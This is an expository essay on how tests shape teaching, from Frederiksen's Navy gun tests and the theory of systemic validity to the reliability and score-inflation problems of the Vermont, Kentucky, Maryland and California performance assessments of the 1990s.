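Limiting multiple choice, as Texas did, makes most sense if better test questions lead to better teaching. The psychologist Norman Frederiksen saw this happen in the US Navy during the Second World War and described it in *The Real Test Bias* (1984). At a school for gunner's mates, who maintain a ship's guns, instructors lectured from the manuals and set written tests. The trainees with the best grades tended to be the best readers, even though the job was mechanical. Frederiksen's group introduced tests in which trainees took apart and reassembled pieces of real guns.

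The first trainees did badly, and the instructors complained that the tests were too hard. Then, without being told to teach differently, the instructors moved out the chairs and the lecture podium and brought in more guns for practice. Scores improved greatly, and mechanical aptitude replaced verbal ability as the best predictor of grades.

The change in predictors is weak evidence about teaching, since a hands-on test would favour people with mechanical aptitude however the school taught them. The rearranged classroom and the higher scores are better evidence. The case was also unusually easy, because the test was part of the job, so a trainee who practised only for the exam was still learning to service a gun.

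Frederiksen thought schools were doing the reverse. Cheap multiple-choice tests had driven out written-answer tests, and teachers under pressure to raise scores neglected whatever the cheap tests left out. This neglect is the "bias" in his title. He accepted that format makes little difference in testing basic skills, but he worried about complex problem-solving, where he thought it mattered. In an earlier report with the same title, Frederiksen (1981) suggested that schools could justify the cost of slower tests by also using them in lessons for practice and feedback.

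### Systemic validity

John Frederiksen and Allan Collins turned this concern into a proposal for designing tests. In *A systems approach to educational testing* (1989), they call a test systemically valid if it leads schools to change how they teach, and students to change how they learn, in ways that develop the skills the test is meant to measure. Evidence of systemic validity would be an improvement in those skills after the test had been in use for some time.

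Frederiksen and Collins start by distinguishing direct tests from indirect ones. A direct test of writing has students write something, while an indirect one might have them correct grammar. The indirect test can work well at first, because students who read and write a lot usually pick up grammar. But once the results matter, teachers can raise scores by drilling grammar, which makes lessons worse without improving students' writing. Frederiksen and Collins hoped that the obvious way to prepare for a direct test would be to practise the skill itself.

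Direct tasks usually need a human judge, so the proposal is largely about making judgement consistent and teaching it to markers, teachers and students. The designers would choose tasks that cover the whole skill and name the few qualities that matter in each, such as clarity or persuasiveness in an essay. They would publish a library of sample answers at every level, with comments by expert markers. Teachers and students would learn to score from the same library, until students could judge their own work almost as reliably as the official markers could. Students would also get feedback and could take the test more than once.

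For the paper-towel experiment, pupils might read three reports by other children, see why an expert rated one of them highly, and then score a fourth themselves. A pupil who notices that the fourth child used more water on one towel has learned something about fair comparisons. Frederiksen and Collins wanted the standards to be as open as possible because they thought preparing to meet them would be worthwhile, whereas exam boards usually keep their questions secret to stop people preparing too narrowly.

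Their definition makes systemic validity hard to establish. Higher scores on the test aren't enough, as the district that changed its mathematics test illustrates. Someone has to measure the skill separately, before and after schools adapt to the test. A test's systemic validity may also differ from place to place, because it depends on what teachers are able and willing to do.

### Are consequences part of validity?

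The psychologist Truman Kelley wrote in 1927 that validity was about whether a test really measures what it purports to measure. That view prevailed for the first half of the twentieth century, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (2011). It did not obviously include a test's effect on lessons.

Samuel Messick of ETS proposed a framework for judging tests in *Validity*, a 1989 handbook chapter that the education researcher Lorrie Shepard's *Evaluating Test Validity* calls a landmark. He had set out the framework two years earlier in a book-length report with the same title. It distinguishes two functions of testing, interpreting scores and using them, and two ways of justifying each, by evidence and by consequences. Someone who defends a school-leaving exam would therefore have to consider what happens to the pupils who fail it, as well as what their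 scores mean. Messick insisted that these were all aspects of a single concept, construct validity. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* criticised the older division of validity into separate types, partly because it ignored the social consequences of using scores.

Messick argued that a bad effect counts against a test's validity only if it comes from something the test leaves out (construct underrepresentation) or wrongly includes (construct-irrelevant variance). People often take him to have said that any test with bad effects is invalid. Suppose a mathematics exam fails many recent immigrants. If they know the mathematics but can't follow the long-winded questions, the exam is partly measuring English, and the failures are evidence against its validity. If they haven't been taught the mathematics, the exam has measured what it was meant to, though the failures are just as serious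 for them.

Messick applied the same reasoning to teaching in a 1996 article on language tests. Whatever the quality of a test, the teaching that accompanies it can be good or bad for reasons unrelated to the test. He therefore advised test designers to concentrate on covering as much of the skill as possible and including as little as possible that is irrelevant to it, since this made good effects on teaching more likely.

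Two measurement specialists, James Popham and William Mehrens, objected to the idea in 1997. They agreed that people who make and use tests should care about the consequences, but wanted to keep the word "validity" for the accuracy of what people infer from scores. For example, a test might correctly show that a girl can't multiply fractions, and her school might then put her in a remedial class where she learns nothing. Calling the test invalid would blur the difference between the accurate inference and the bad decision, and make it harder to see that the remedial class needs fixing. Popham also expected the broader meaning to confuse teachers and policymakers.

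Shepard replied in the same journal issue that consequences can't be separated so neatly, because people build and buy tests for a purpose. A district might use a readiness test to decide which children should wait a year before starting kindergarten. The test may accurately predict who will struggle, but the district also assumes that those children will be better off waiting, and they may be the ones who would gain most from starting. Shepard argued that anyone who validates this use of the test has to check that assumption too.

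Shepard (2016) conceded that Messick's two-by-two scheme had been a mistake, since it encouraged people to separate things that belong together. She used Michael Kane's method to answer the complaint that a broad definition gives researchers an endless list of things to check. In this method, researchers write down the claims that a particular use of a test depends on and investigate the most critical ones first.

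I find Popham and Mehrens persuasive about the fractions test, because the school's choice of remedial class was a separate decision. I find Shepard persuasive about the readiness test, because its only purpose was to delay some children's entry. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the word "validity" should cover. This matters in practice mainly because test publishers have to provide evidence of validity and may feel free to ignore anything the word doesn't cover.

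The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* took a position close to Messick's narrower claim. A school that drops science to make time for mathematics may still have valid mathematics scores. But anyone who promotes a test by claiming it will improve teaching is responsible for evaluating that claim. The *Standards* also mentions that when a state switches to computer marking to get more consistent grades, it loses the benefit of training its teachers to grade consistently.

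Under these rules, a test's supporters may claim that it has the effects on teaching that Frederiksen and Collins wanted, but they then have to prove it. The rules may change. In *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) announced a committee to revise them, and AERA and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) were still asking their members for comments in 2026.

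### What happened in language classrooms

Researchers who study language tests call a test's effect on teaching and learning "washback," and many had assumed it existed. Few had gone into classrooms to look for it, and Alderson and Wall (1993), in *Does Washback Exist?*, pointed out how little evidence there was. They split the idea into 15 hypotheses, including that a test affects what teachers teach, that it affects how they teach, and that it affects some teachers but not others.

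Wall and Alderson studied the effects of a new school-leaving exam in English in Sri Lanka. The government had introduced it to support new textbooks that emphasised using the language for real purposes. Teachers changed what they taught, spending more time on the kinds of task in the exam as it approached, but the researchers found no sign that the exam had changed how they taught. Many teachers hadn't understood the approach behind the textbooks, and they couldn't learn it from the exam.

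Hong Kong had a similar experience in the 1990s, when it revised its English exam and replaced reading aloud with role play and group discussion. Liying Cheng found that the new activities soon appeared in lessons, helped by publishers who quickly brought out new textbooks. Teachers' underlying methods changed much less. This makes sense because a teacher can copy an activity from a sample paper within a week, but learning to run a discussion that develops students' English takes longer.

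Teachers also respond differently to the same test. Alderson and Hamp-Lyons (1996) observed two teachers who each taught ordinary English classes and preparation classes for TOEFL, an English test for applicants to American universities. The test affected both teachers' lessons, but not in the same way or to the same degree. In Israel, Shohamy and colleagues (1996) studied two language tests several years after they were introduced. An Arabic test that had little effect on pupils' futures had almost stopped influencing lessons, while an English oral exam that counted towards the school-leaving certificate had gained influence.

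The most encouraging case comes from a university in Turkey that taught in English. Arthur Hughes describes how it replaced a multiple-choice English test with one based on what its students would have to do, such as reading textbooks and taking notes in lectures. The preparatory course got a new syllabus and new books, and its teachers taught differently. Hughes reports that the students' English reached a higher standard than ever before at the university. As in the Navy, the test closely resembled what the students would do next, and the staff could reorganise the whole course around it. A national exam affects thousands of teachers, and not all of them can reorganise their courses this way.

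Most of these studies looked at lessons, not how much students learned. They show that an exam can change teaching, but systemic validity also requires that the change help students learn the skills the exam is meant to measure.

### Does a direct task stay a good target?

Frederiksen and Collins had assumed the most important point, that direct and open tests lead to better teaching. Linn, Baker and Dunbar were sympathetic to the proposal but wanted evidence for this. In *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment* (1991), they argued that nobody should presume a test is better because its tasks look more realistic. They proposed eight criteria for judging any test: its consequences, its fairness, how far results carry over to other tasks, how complex the thinking is, the quality of the content, how much of the subject it covers, how meaningful it is to students, and its cost.

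Direct tests don't automatically pass all eight. In the 1988 NAEP, for instance, the gap between Black and white fourth-graders was about as large in writing, where pupils wrote essays (0.72 standard deviations), as in reading, where most questions were multiple choice (0.70). Some people had hoped that written tests would shrink such gaps.

Linn and colleagues also give examples of how teachers could spoil a direct task. Teachers might drill pupils in a formula for short essays, as Hillocks found with some state exams. In one question from California's state testing programme, a boy called James knows that half of his school's students get into the local public university and half get into a private college. He concludes that he will certainly get into one of them, and pupils have to explain why he may be wrong. He may be wrong because both places may accept the same students. The question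 is good the first time, but if a similar one came up every year, pupils could answer it by memorising a drawing of two overlapping circles.

This had already happened with geometry in New York, in a case Linn and colleagues take from the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld. A teacher had won recognition for his students' results on the state exam, which he got by having them memorise the twelve proofs that might come up. Writing out a proof is about as direct a test of proving things as possible, but with only twelve possible proofs, it became a test of memory.

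A small calculation shows why a direct test helps but isn't enough. Suppose a teacher has 20 hours to prepare a class for an essay test. Each hour of drilling a formula raises the average mark by 0.3 points, but raises the quality of pupils' writing on other tasks by only 0.1. Each hour of varied writing raises both by 0.2. A teacher who is judged by marks will choose the formula, so marks go up by 6 points and writing by 2, when varied practice would have raised both by 4. If the state had used a grammar test instead, and grammar drills did nothing for writing, the pupils' writing would not have improved. The essay test is therefore better than the grammar test, but pupils' writing still improves only half as much as it could have. The essay test is a safe target only if no shortcut raises marks faster than real practice does.

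Publishing the scoring standards could make this better or worse. A pupil who studies a library of good essays may learn what makes an argument convincing, or may just notice that the best ones all open with a question and give three reasons, and copy that. More precise descriptions of what earns marks make it easier for markers to agree, but also for pupils to supply the described features without the other qualities of a good essay.

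Preparing for a specific test doesn't always raise scores more than general teaching does. *Washback to Learning Outcomes* (Green, 2007) compared students on courses for IELTS, an English test that includes essays, with students on British universities' general courses in academic English. The students who prepared for IELTS had no clear advantage in how much their IELTS writing scores improved. Frederiksen and Collins would have hoped for this result, but the students weren't randomly assigned to courses, and the courses lasted only a few weeks, while schools have longer to learn what markers like.

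The gun test had one more advantage over the essay and the proof. A gunner's mate works on a limited number of guns, so the school could test much of the job, and memorising how to reassemble a gun is part of doing that job well. Writing and mathematics matter mostly because people can use them on problems they haven't seen before. To test that directly, examiners need a steady supply of unfamiliar tasks and enough of them to cover the subject, but a test has room for only a few long tasks. Frederiksen and Collins listed coverage as a requirement but had not run a system that met it under pressure. Vermont, Kentucky and Maryland soon tried versions of the idea statewide.

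## Vermont's portfolios: why scores of students' work were unreliable

In the late 1980s Vermont had no regular statewide test, and officials were under pressure to show how its pupils were doing. They wanted to avoid the narrow teaching that test-based accountability seemed to have caused in other states, and to leave teachers free to choose their own methods. They chose portfolios, collections of work that pupils produce over a school year. No state had made portfolios the core of its assessment before. In 1991–92, after a pilot, fourth- and eighth-graders across the state compiled portfolios in mathematics and writing.

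The research organisation RAND evaluated the programme from the pilot onwards. Its main report on the first full year is Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1993), *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?*

### What pupils handed in

A mathematics portfolio contained five to seven of the pupil's best pieces. In one suggested puzzle, pupils had to work out how to boil an egg for 15 minutes using a seven-minute and an eleven-minute hourglass. (The solution is to start both, put the egg in when the smaller one runs out, and turn the larger one over when it runs out four minutes later.) In a longer investigation, pupils cut squares from the corners of a sheet of graph paper, folded the sheet into an open box, and found which size of square gave the greatest volume.

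Volunteer teachers met at seven regional sites to mark the portfolios. They scored each piece from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, such as understanding of the task and clarity of presentation, so one portfolio could need 49 scores.

A writing portfolio included the piece the pupil considered their best, a letter explaining that choice, a poem or story, a personal response to something such as a book or news event, and prose from other school subjects. The pupil's own teacher scored the best piece, and then the rest as a set, on five qualities: purpose, organisation, details, voice and correct usage. Other teachers then re-marked a sample to bring everyone to a common standard, which is called moderation.

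The state wanted to report the share of pupils at each level and to compare schools and districts. It never planned to publish scores for individual children.

### How little the markers agreed

RAND correlated the scores that two markers gave to the same work. *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues, 1993) reported average correlations of 0.33 to 0.43, depending on the subject and grade. At 0.35, one marker's scores predict only about 12% of the variance in another's. These correlations don't measure how much a student's score depended on which work happened to be marked.

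Counting how often markers gave identical scores can make the scoring look much more reliable than it was. On one of the seven qualities scored in mathematics, which covered the conclusions and generalisations pupils drew from their work, two markers agreed on the score for 89% of eighth-graders. But nearly everyone got a 1, so pairing the scores at random would have produced 85% agreement.

Markers of the writing portfolios seem to have formed a general impression of each portfolio and let it influence every score. In fourth grade, one marker's scores for two different qualities correlated at 0.57, while two markers' scores for the same quality correlated at only 0.34. Teachers marked their own pupils at most 0.04 points higher, on average, than other teachers did, so favouritism doesn't explain the unreliable scores.

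The state dropped most of its plans for the 1992 scores. Random errors in marking spread scores out, so too many pupils get very high or very low scores and the share at each level is wrong. In fourth-grade mathematics, 17% of pupils scored 2 for understanding the task, but Koretz and colleagues estimated that only about 8% should have. Statewide averages were still accurate to within a tenth of a point because there were so many portfolios. The education commissioner, Richard Mills, announced that Vermont would report only statewide portfolio results, according to Education Week (1992).

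Comparisons between schools would have been unreliable even if every marker had agreed, because the median school had only 24 fourth-graders, too few for a precise average.

### Why they disagreed

The scoring scales were part of the problem. In writing, the four levels were labelled from "rarely" to "extensively", but their descriptions were mostly about quality, not frequency. Mathematics markers had to keep 28 levels in mind, four for each of the seven qualities they scored.

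Vermont also used many markers, with 99 scoring the 803 fourth-grade mathematics portfolios in RAND's sample. Officials wanted as many teachers as possible to learn to mark because they expected this to improve teaching, much as Frederiksen and Collins had proposed. But this left less training for each teacher. RAND heard that many writing teachers had been told a score within one point was "close enough". By that standard, a large share of random scores on a four-point scale would count as agreement.

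The tasks also differed between classrooms. In 100 mathematics portfolios from six classrooms, Koretz and colleagues found 154 different tasks, only eight of which appeared in more than one classroom. A marker might have to decide whether one child had explained the hourglass problem better than another had explained the box problem.

Vermont's separate writing test helps narrow down the causes. All pupils in a grade wrote on the same topic, and markers hired by a contractor scored the essays on the same five qualities as the portfolios. Two markers' total scores correlated at 0.87 in fourth grade and 0.82 in eighth, compared with 0.49 and 0.60 for the portfolios. The scales therefore can't have been the only cause of the portfolios' low reliability. But the test differed from the portfolios in both its tasks and its markers, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

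In 1993 Vermont changed the marking while teachers went on choosing their own tasks. All the markers worked at one site for five days. Twice a day they scored pieces that already had an agreed score and discussed where they differed. Koretz, Klein and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year*, reported these correlations between two markers' total scores:

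| Portfolio | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The new procedure probably explains much of the gain in mathematics, but it did little for writing. Koretz told Education Week (1993) that he expected only gradual improvement in such a complex programme. Five years later, a critical commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *‘Leading the Nation’--Where?*, claimed that Vermont teachers still disagreed with experts' scores for sample essays more often than not.

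The improved mathematics scores were also less useful than the state had hoped. They were now reliable enough to average over supervisory unions (groups of neighbouring districts). But in fourth grade, 54 of the 58 unions averaged between 2.0 and 2.3, and by RAND's more cautious estimate, only five differed from the state average by more than chance would explain.

### When performance depends on the task

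Markers can agree perfectly on the score for a piece of work that is a poor guide to what the pupil can usually do. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) measured how much of the error in scores comes from markers and how much from tasks. They used five datasets: the study with the paper-towel experiment, a set of mathematics tasks, California's state science assessment, and hands-on job tests for Navy machinists and Marine riflemen.

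Differences between markers were negligible in all five. These markers had an easier job than Vermont's because everyone they compared had done the same tasks. The main source of error was that different people did well on different tasks. This accounted for 82% of the variance in scores in the paper-towel study, 49% in mathematics and 48% in the California assessment.

A small example shows why extra markers can't fix this. Suppose that when one marker scores one task, 30% of the variance comes from pupils' general ability, 50% from how well the task happens to suit each pupil, and 20% from the marker. With t tasks, each scored by m markers,

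reliability = 30 ÷ (30 + 50/t + 20/(m × t))

With one task and one marker, reliability is 0.30. Having ten markers score that task raises it only to 30 ÷ (30 + 50 + 2), or 0.37, and no number of markers can raise it above 0.375. Having one marker score ten tasks takes the same amount of marking but raises reliability to 30 ÷ (30 + 5 + 2), or 0.81. With two markers per task, eight tasks are enough to reach 0.80, but they require 16 markings instead of ten.

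Shavelson and colleagues estimated that reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 8 tasks in the California assessment, 15 in mathematics, 23 in the paper-towel study and 35 for the Marines. California's tasks took about 15 minutes each, so eight would take about two hours.

Some of the apparent effect of the task may be inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Shavelson and colleagues had 26 pupils do the paper-towel experiment and another on the behaviour of sow bugs in May, then repeat both in October. Lasting differences in which experiment suited which pupil accounted for 32% of the variance, while 59% came from pupils doing relatively better on one experiment in May and on the other in October. The sample is very small, but most studies can't make this distinction because they give each task only once. A follow-up paper, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance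 Assessments*, addresses this problem. The remedy for test designers is much the same either way, because adding tasks averages out both kinds of variation.

Vermont's mathematics portfolio scores were unreliable both because markers disagreed and because pupils did better on some pieces than others. For a typical quality scored in fourth grade, general differences between pupils made up 15% of the variance in scores for single pieces, and differences in how well each pupil did from piece to piece made up 23%. Nearly all the rest was disagreement between markers or unexplained noise. On these figures, the average of five pieces scored by one marker would have a reliability of about 0.34. Removing all the disagreement and noise would raise it to 15 ÷ (15 + 23/5), or 0.77. Vermont therefore most urgently needed better marking, but that alone would still have left the scores too unreliable for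 important decisions about individual children.

The same caution applies to the high agreement on Vermont's writing test, which had only one essay. Koretz and colleagues cite figures from the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, a widely used set of school tests, where two markers' scores for the same essay correlated at 0.88 or higher. But pupils' scores on essays in two different genres correlated at only 0.38 in fourth grade and 0.28 in eighth, even after correction for marker error.

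### What changed in lessons

RAND's summary, *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995), concludes that the programme had largely failed to provide good data but had promising effects on teaching. The evidence on teaching comes mostly from teachers and principals. In a 1993 survey, 83% of fourth-grade teachers and 63% of eighth-grade teachers said they spent more time on problem-solving techniques than before the portfolios (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program*, 1994). Even more teachers said their pupils now spent more time writing about mathematics.

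To make time for portfolios, most teachers spent less time on computation, and 44% of fourth-grade teachers spent less on subjects other than mathematics and writing. In the first year, mathematics portfolios took up about 15 hours of class time a month in fourth grade and 10 in eighth. Teachers spent about another 17 hours a month finding tasks, preparing lessons and evaluating the work. Most principals called the programme burdensome, yet nearly half had already extended portfolios to other grades or subjects, and more than 70% had by the following year.

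That expansion is probably the best evidence that schools valued the portfolios, because it took time and the state didn't require it. The reports about lessons are weaker evidence. Teachers knew what the state hoped to hear and were comparing their lessons with what they remembered from before the programme. Only about half of fourth-grade teachers and 41% of eighth-grade teachers returned the 1993 survey. Most also said they were spending more time on portfolios than the year before, but the hours they reported were about a third lower than in the previous survey. A change in how RAND asked about hours may explain part of this.

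Teachers may also have meant different things by "problem solving". *Portfolio-driven reform* (1996), a later RAND study, found that fourth-grade teachers had no shared understanding of it and tended to rely on the scoring scales to guide pupils' work. Some markers thought colleagues were setting tasks too easy for their grade, apparently to help pupils show the qualities that earned marks.

Systemic validity requires that pupils become better at mathematics, but nobody measured directly whether they had. About half the teachers surveyed in 1993 thought pupils were learning it better because of the portfolios, 40% saw no difference and 9% thought they were learning it worse.

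### The price of more reliable scores

RAND's suggestions for improving the scores included training fewer markers more thoroughly, limiting the kinds of task and combining the separate scores into totals. Progress was slowest in writing. For that subject, *The reliability of Vermont portfolio scores in the 1992-93 school year* (1994), RAND's own edition of the 1993 report, also suggests simpler scales, perhaps a different one for each genre.

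Most of these changes would have meant giving up something the programme's founders wanted. Fewer markers would mean fewer teachers learning from the marking, and common tasks would limit teachers' freedom. One teacher complained that the state wanted portfolios "scored like a bubble test". Reporting totals would have sacrificed the least. Totals hide the detail that was supposed to guide teaching, but in the writing portfolios the separate scores for the five qualities added little, because they were almost perfectly correlated after correction for marker error.

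The rules about help involved a similar choice. In 1993, 71% of fourth-grade mathematics teachers barred parents and other outsiders from helping with best pieces, while the rest allowed it on at least some. Only about a fifth of teachers made pupils say what help they had received, so a marker often couldn't tell how much of the work was the child's. Helping a pupil revise a piece can be good teaching, but comparing two classrooms is unfair if only one allows such help.

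Portfolio scores in another large programme were more reliable than Vermont's, at least in some subjects. According to *A Report on the Reliability of a Large-Scale Portfolio Assessment*, the programme's language arts scores were reasonably reliable across both markers and pieces of work. In mathematics the markers agreed well enough, but the scores were still unreliable. In science, neither marker agreement nor score reliability was adequate. The researchers estimated that ten markings per student in each subject (five entries, each scored by two markers) could be enough for decisions about individual students.

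## Kentucky and Maryland: performance tests with high stakes, and their end

Vermont neither rewarded nor punished schools for their portfolio scores. In the same years, Kentucky and Maryland attached consequences to performance tests, which gave teachers a much stronger reason to raise scores. Like Frederiksen and Collins, reformers in both states hoped that if the tasks were good enough, teaching to the test would be good teaching.

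### Tasks, rewards and penalties

The Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS) began in 1992, under a law that replaced the state's entire education system. Education Week described it in 1995 as consisting of essays, physical tasks and collected classwork. The advocacy group FairTest rated it one of the country's best state programmes, partly because it made little use of multiple choice. Kentucky used KIRIS mainly to judge schools. According to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, individual pupils' scores couldn't be compared directly because of the way the state sampled questions.

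The state rated each pupil's work at one of four levels and turned these ratings into a school index. "Novice" counted as 0, "apprentice" as 40, "proficient" as 100 and "distinguished" as 140. Every school was supposed to reach an average of 100 within 20 years, so every two years it had to close a tenth of the gap between its starting score and 100. A school that started at 35 had to reach 41.5 in the first two years. Schools that beat their targets earned money for their staff, while those that fell far enough behind could face a state takeover.

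Maryland's School Performance Assessment Program (MSPAP), first given in 1991, tested grades 3, 5 and 8 in six subject areas. Its tasks had several steps built around a common theme, and one task might cover mathematics, reading and science together. The Abell Foundation's *Psychometric Review of the MSPAP*, written while the programme was running, also describes unscored activities that introduced pupils to the material beforehand. Under the harshest penalty, "reconstitution", the state could replace a school's principal and teachers. Education Week reported that in 1995 the state superintendent was about to name up to 12 schools that might face it.

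Such penalties were spreading. By 1999, 16 states had the legal power to reconstitute failing schools and 13 paid successful ones, according to *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025).

Rewards based on a school's progress need precise scores, because a change in scores from one year's pupils to the next can easily be luck. Suppose a Kentucky school tests 40 pupils a year and their index scores in one subject have a standard deviation of 35. If the state compares one starting year with the average of the next two, the difference has a standard error of about 6.8 points. A school that needs to gain 6.5 points but hasn't improved would still reach its target by chance about one time in six. Averaging two years for the starting score as well would cut that to about one in eight. KIRIS combined several subjects, which would reduce the noise, but errors in marking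 would add to it.

In 1998 a report for Kentucky's lawmakers recommended changing the cycle of testing and rewards. Its authors would otherwise be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions", according to Education Week. Teachers would have had to wait at least two more years for promised money, and some educators feared that the programme would lose its credibility because of the delay.

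### Kentucky's gains on other tests

KIRIS scores rose quickly. In 1997 the state announced gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics (White, 1997, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*).

In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether pupils had really learned that much more. They checked the gains against other tests, as Koretz's team had done in the district that changed its test. In fourth-grade mathematics, KIRIS scores rose by about 0.6 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, while Kentucky's scores on the national assessment, NAEP, rose by less than 0.2. In eighth grade, the gains were about 0.5 on KIRIS and a little over 0.1 on NAEP.

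The gap was even wider in reading. Fourth-graders' KIRIS scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in the first two years, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the original group to above 77% of it. Their NAEP scores didn't rise. High-school students also made large gains on KIRIS, while scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, hardly changed.

The ACT is the weaker comparison because it was a multiple-choice test taken mainly by students who planned to go to college, so it could have missed progress among other students or in skills such as writing. NAEP is a stronger comparison because it included written questions and Kentucky drew on its frameworks when designing KIRIS. Students may have made less effort on NAEP because it had no consequences, but that should affect the earlier and later results about equally, so the change between them should still be roughly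 right.

Part of the discrepancy may come from KIRIS scores that were too low at the start. A pupil who has never had to explain a mathematical method in writing may do badly the first time, even if they understand it. Once the pupil is used to such questions, the score goes up without any new learning of mathematics, though it may also be more accurate. Kentucky's teachers thought something like this had happened. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that they credited their schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills, even though they stood to earn bonuses from those gains. But pupils can only get used to a new format once, so familiarity is a less convincing explanation for gains that continued year after year.

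Kentucky's fourth-graders did later improve on NAEP's reading test, scoring higher in 1998 than in 1994, though critics suspected that schools had raised the average by excluding more pupils with disabilities. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as originally reported. The reforms might have improved reading slowly while KIRIS scores overstated how fast it was improving. But Kentucky had changed its whole school system at once, including how it paid for schools, so nobody can credit the test alone with the gain.

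Kentucky's record is strong evidence that open-ended tasks don't prevent score inflation. It doesn't show whether scores on these tasks inflate more or less than multiple-choice scores, since no comparable state ran a multiple-choice test with the same stakes and reforms. Roughly a quarter of Kentucky's gain in mathematics carried over to NAEP. In the district that changed its multiple-choice test, almost none of the gain carried over to another test, but the two places differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to test format.

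### Teaching to the scoring guide

A performance task is harder to predict than a multiple-choice question, but its scoring guide often stays the same from year to year. Markers need stable rules to keep scores comparable, and teachers need to know those rules for the test to guide their lessons. Teachers can therefore prepare pupils to score well under the guide without knowing what the next task will be.

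Suppose a scoring guide for the paper-towel experiment gives one point each for a correct conclusion, a sound reason, a labelled diagram and an example from everyday life. A teacher could train pupils to finish every answer with a diagram and an example. A pupil who doesn't understand fair comparisons could then get two points out of four. The same habit would earn points on a question about magnets or plant growth, so writing new questions every year wouldn't stop this coaching.

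Having new markers score pupils' work on unfamiliar tasks with a different guide can show whether the pupils have learned to explain things better or only to supply what the original guide rewards. If their explanations have improved, the new markers should give them higher scores too.

In Kentucky, Koretz and colleagues found that teachers both made broad changes to their instruction and did focused test preparation. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. A weekly writing lesson could be either, depending on whether pupils are learning to persuade a reader or to satisfy a checklist.

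### What Maryland's studies could measure

*Perceived Effects of the Maryland School Performance Assessment Program* (Koretz, Mitchell and colleagues, 1996) found that Maryland's teachers widely supported MSPAP as a way to reform schools but had mixed opinions of it as a test. Large majorities of both teachers and principals said it had been at least somewhat successful in improving instruction.

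Suzanne Lane, Carol Parke and Clement Stone went further in a series of studies that connected what happened in classrooms with schools' results. One of these, Stone and Lane (2003), *Consequences of a state accountability program*, used growth models to estimate each school's starting level and rate of change in MSPAP scores from 1993 to 1998. It then examined whether these estimates were related to teaching and assessment practices, and to students' learning and motivation. Several of these factors explained a significant amount of the variation in schools' performance over time.

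This is better evidence than teachers' opinions of the programme, because it connects differences in teaching to differences in results. If schools had raised their scores only through cheating or last-minute drills, classroom practices would be unlikely to predict the gains. But a statistically significant relationship can be small, and it doesn't show that the teaching caused the gains. Schools with stable staff and energetic principals might adopt new methods sooner and also improve faster for other reasons.

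The results also can't separate learning from score inflation, because the outcome was the MSPAP score. Lessons that only got pupils used to MSPAP's kind of task would also have raised scores. To show that MSPAP had systemic validity, researchers would have needed to find that schools that changed their teaching most also gained most on a separate test that nobody was preparing for.

### California's test and its opponents

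By 1995 Maryland's programme seemed to have survived. Education Week compared it with the California Learning Assessment System (CLAS), a similar test that had lasted only two years. *The Rise, Fall, and Rise of State Assessment in California 1993-96* (Kirst and Mazzeo, 1996) gives the fullest account of what went wrong in California.

California created CLAS in 1991 and first gave it in spring 1993. A sample reading test shows how much it differed from multiple choice. Pupils read "The New Colossus", Emma Lazarus's poem about the Statue of Liberty, and wrote their first reaction. They picked a line that seemed important, explained why, and interpreted the name "Mother of Exiles". They also filled in an outline with drawings, symbols or words to show what the speaker or a listener might be thinking, then explained their picture. At the end they could add anything else, including what the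 poem meant to them.

Some parents objected that questions like these invaded their children's privacy, and religious groups thought the test undermined parents' moral values. Others disliked the lack of "objective" scores or thought the test neglected basic skills. The education department made matters worse by keeping the questions secret, because publishing them would have meant paying for new ones, and rumours about their content spread. When officials put the 1993 questions on display in July 1994, many parents found them less alarming than they had expected. A secret multiple-choice test would have raised some of the same suspicion, but such tests rarely ask children how they feel about a poem.

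Technical problems gave the critics better arguments. In the first results, published in March 1994, some schools that had done well on earlier tests did badly, including some in the wealthiest parts of the state. The state had marked only a sample of the answers, and in April the Los Angeles Times claimed to have found more than 11,000 violations of the sampling rules. The head of the education department disputed this and said only 150 schools had samples so poor that their results should not have been published.

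He asked a committee of experts led by Lee Cronbach, a Stanford psychologist, to investigate. The committee judged the sampling plan basically sound but poorly carried out. It found the 1993 scores for individual schools too unreliable, and recommended treating future school scores as experimental. It also warned that giving pupils different tasks, which works well for scoring schools, could make individual pupils' scores unfair.

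The three politicians behind CLAS had never agreed which of these scores mattered most. Governor Pete Wilson wanted a result for every child, State Senator Gary Hart wanted to hold schools accountable, and the state superintendent, Bill Honig, wanted performance tasks tied to the curriculum. The original law was vague enough to satisfy all three. In September 1994 Wilson vetoed a bill to continue the programme because, as Education Week reported, pupils wouldn't have received individual scores until at least 1999, and because he thought it tested basic skills poorly.

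Wilson was also running for re-election and had to please religious conservatives. Kirst and Mazzeo think this played some part, but that the conflict over goals would have caused trouble anyway. The replacement, passed a year later, used a separate test for each purpose. The state would pay districts $5 a pupil to use commercial tests for individual scores, and planned to judge schools with a new test that had both multiple-choice and performance questions. A panel made up mostly of parents would check that no question asked about pupils' beliefs on sex, family life, morality or religion.

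### Cost, speed and federal law

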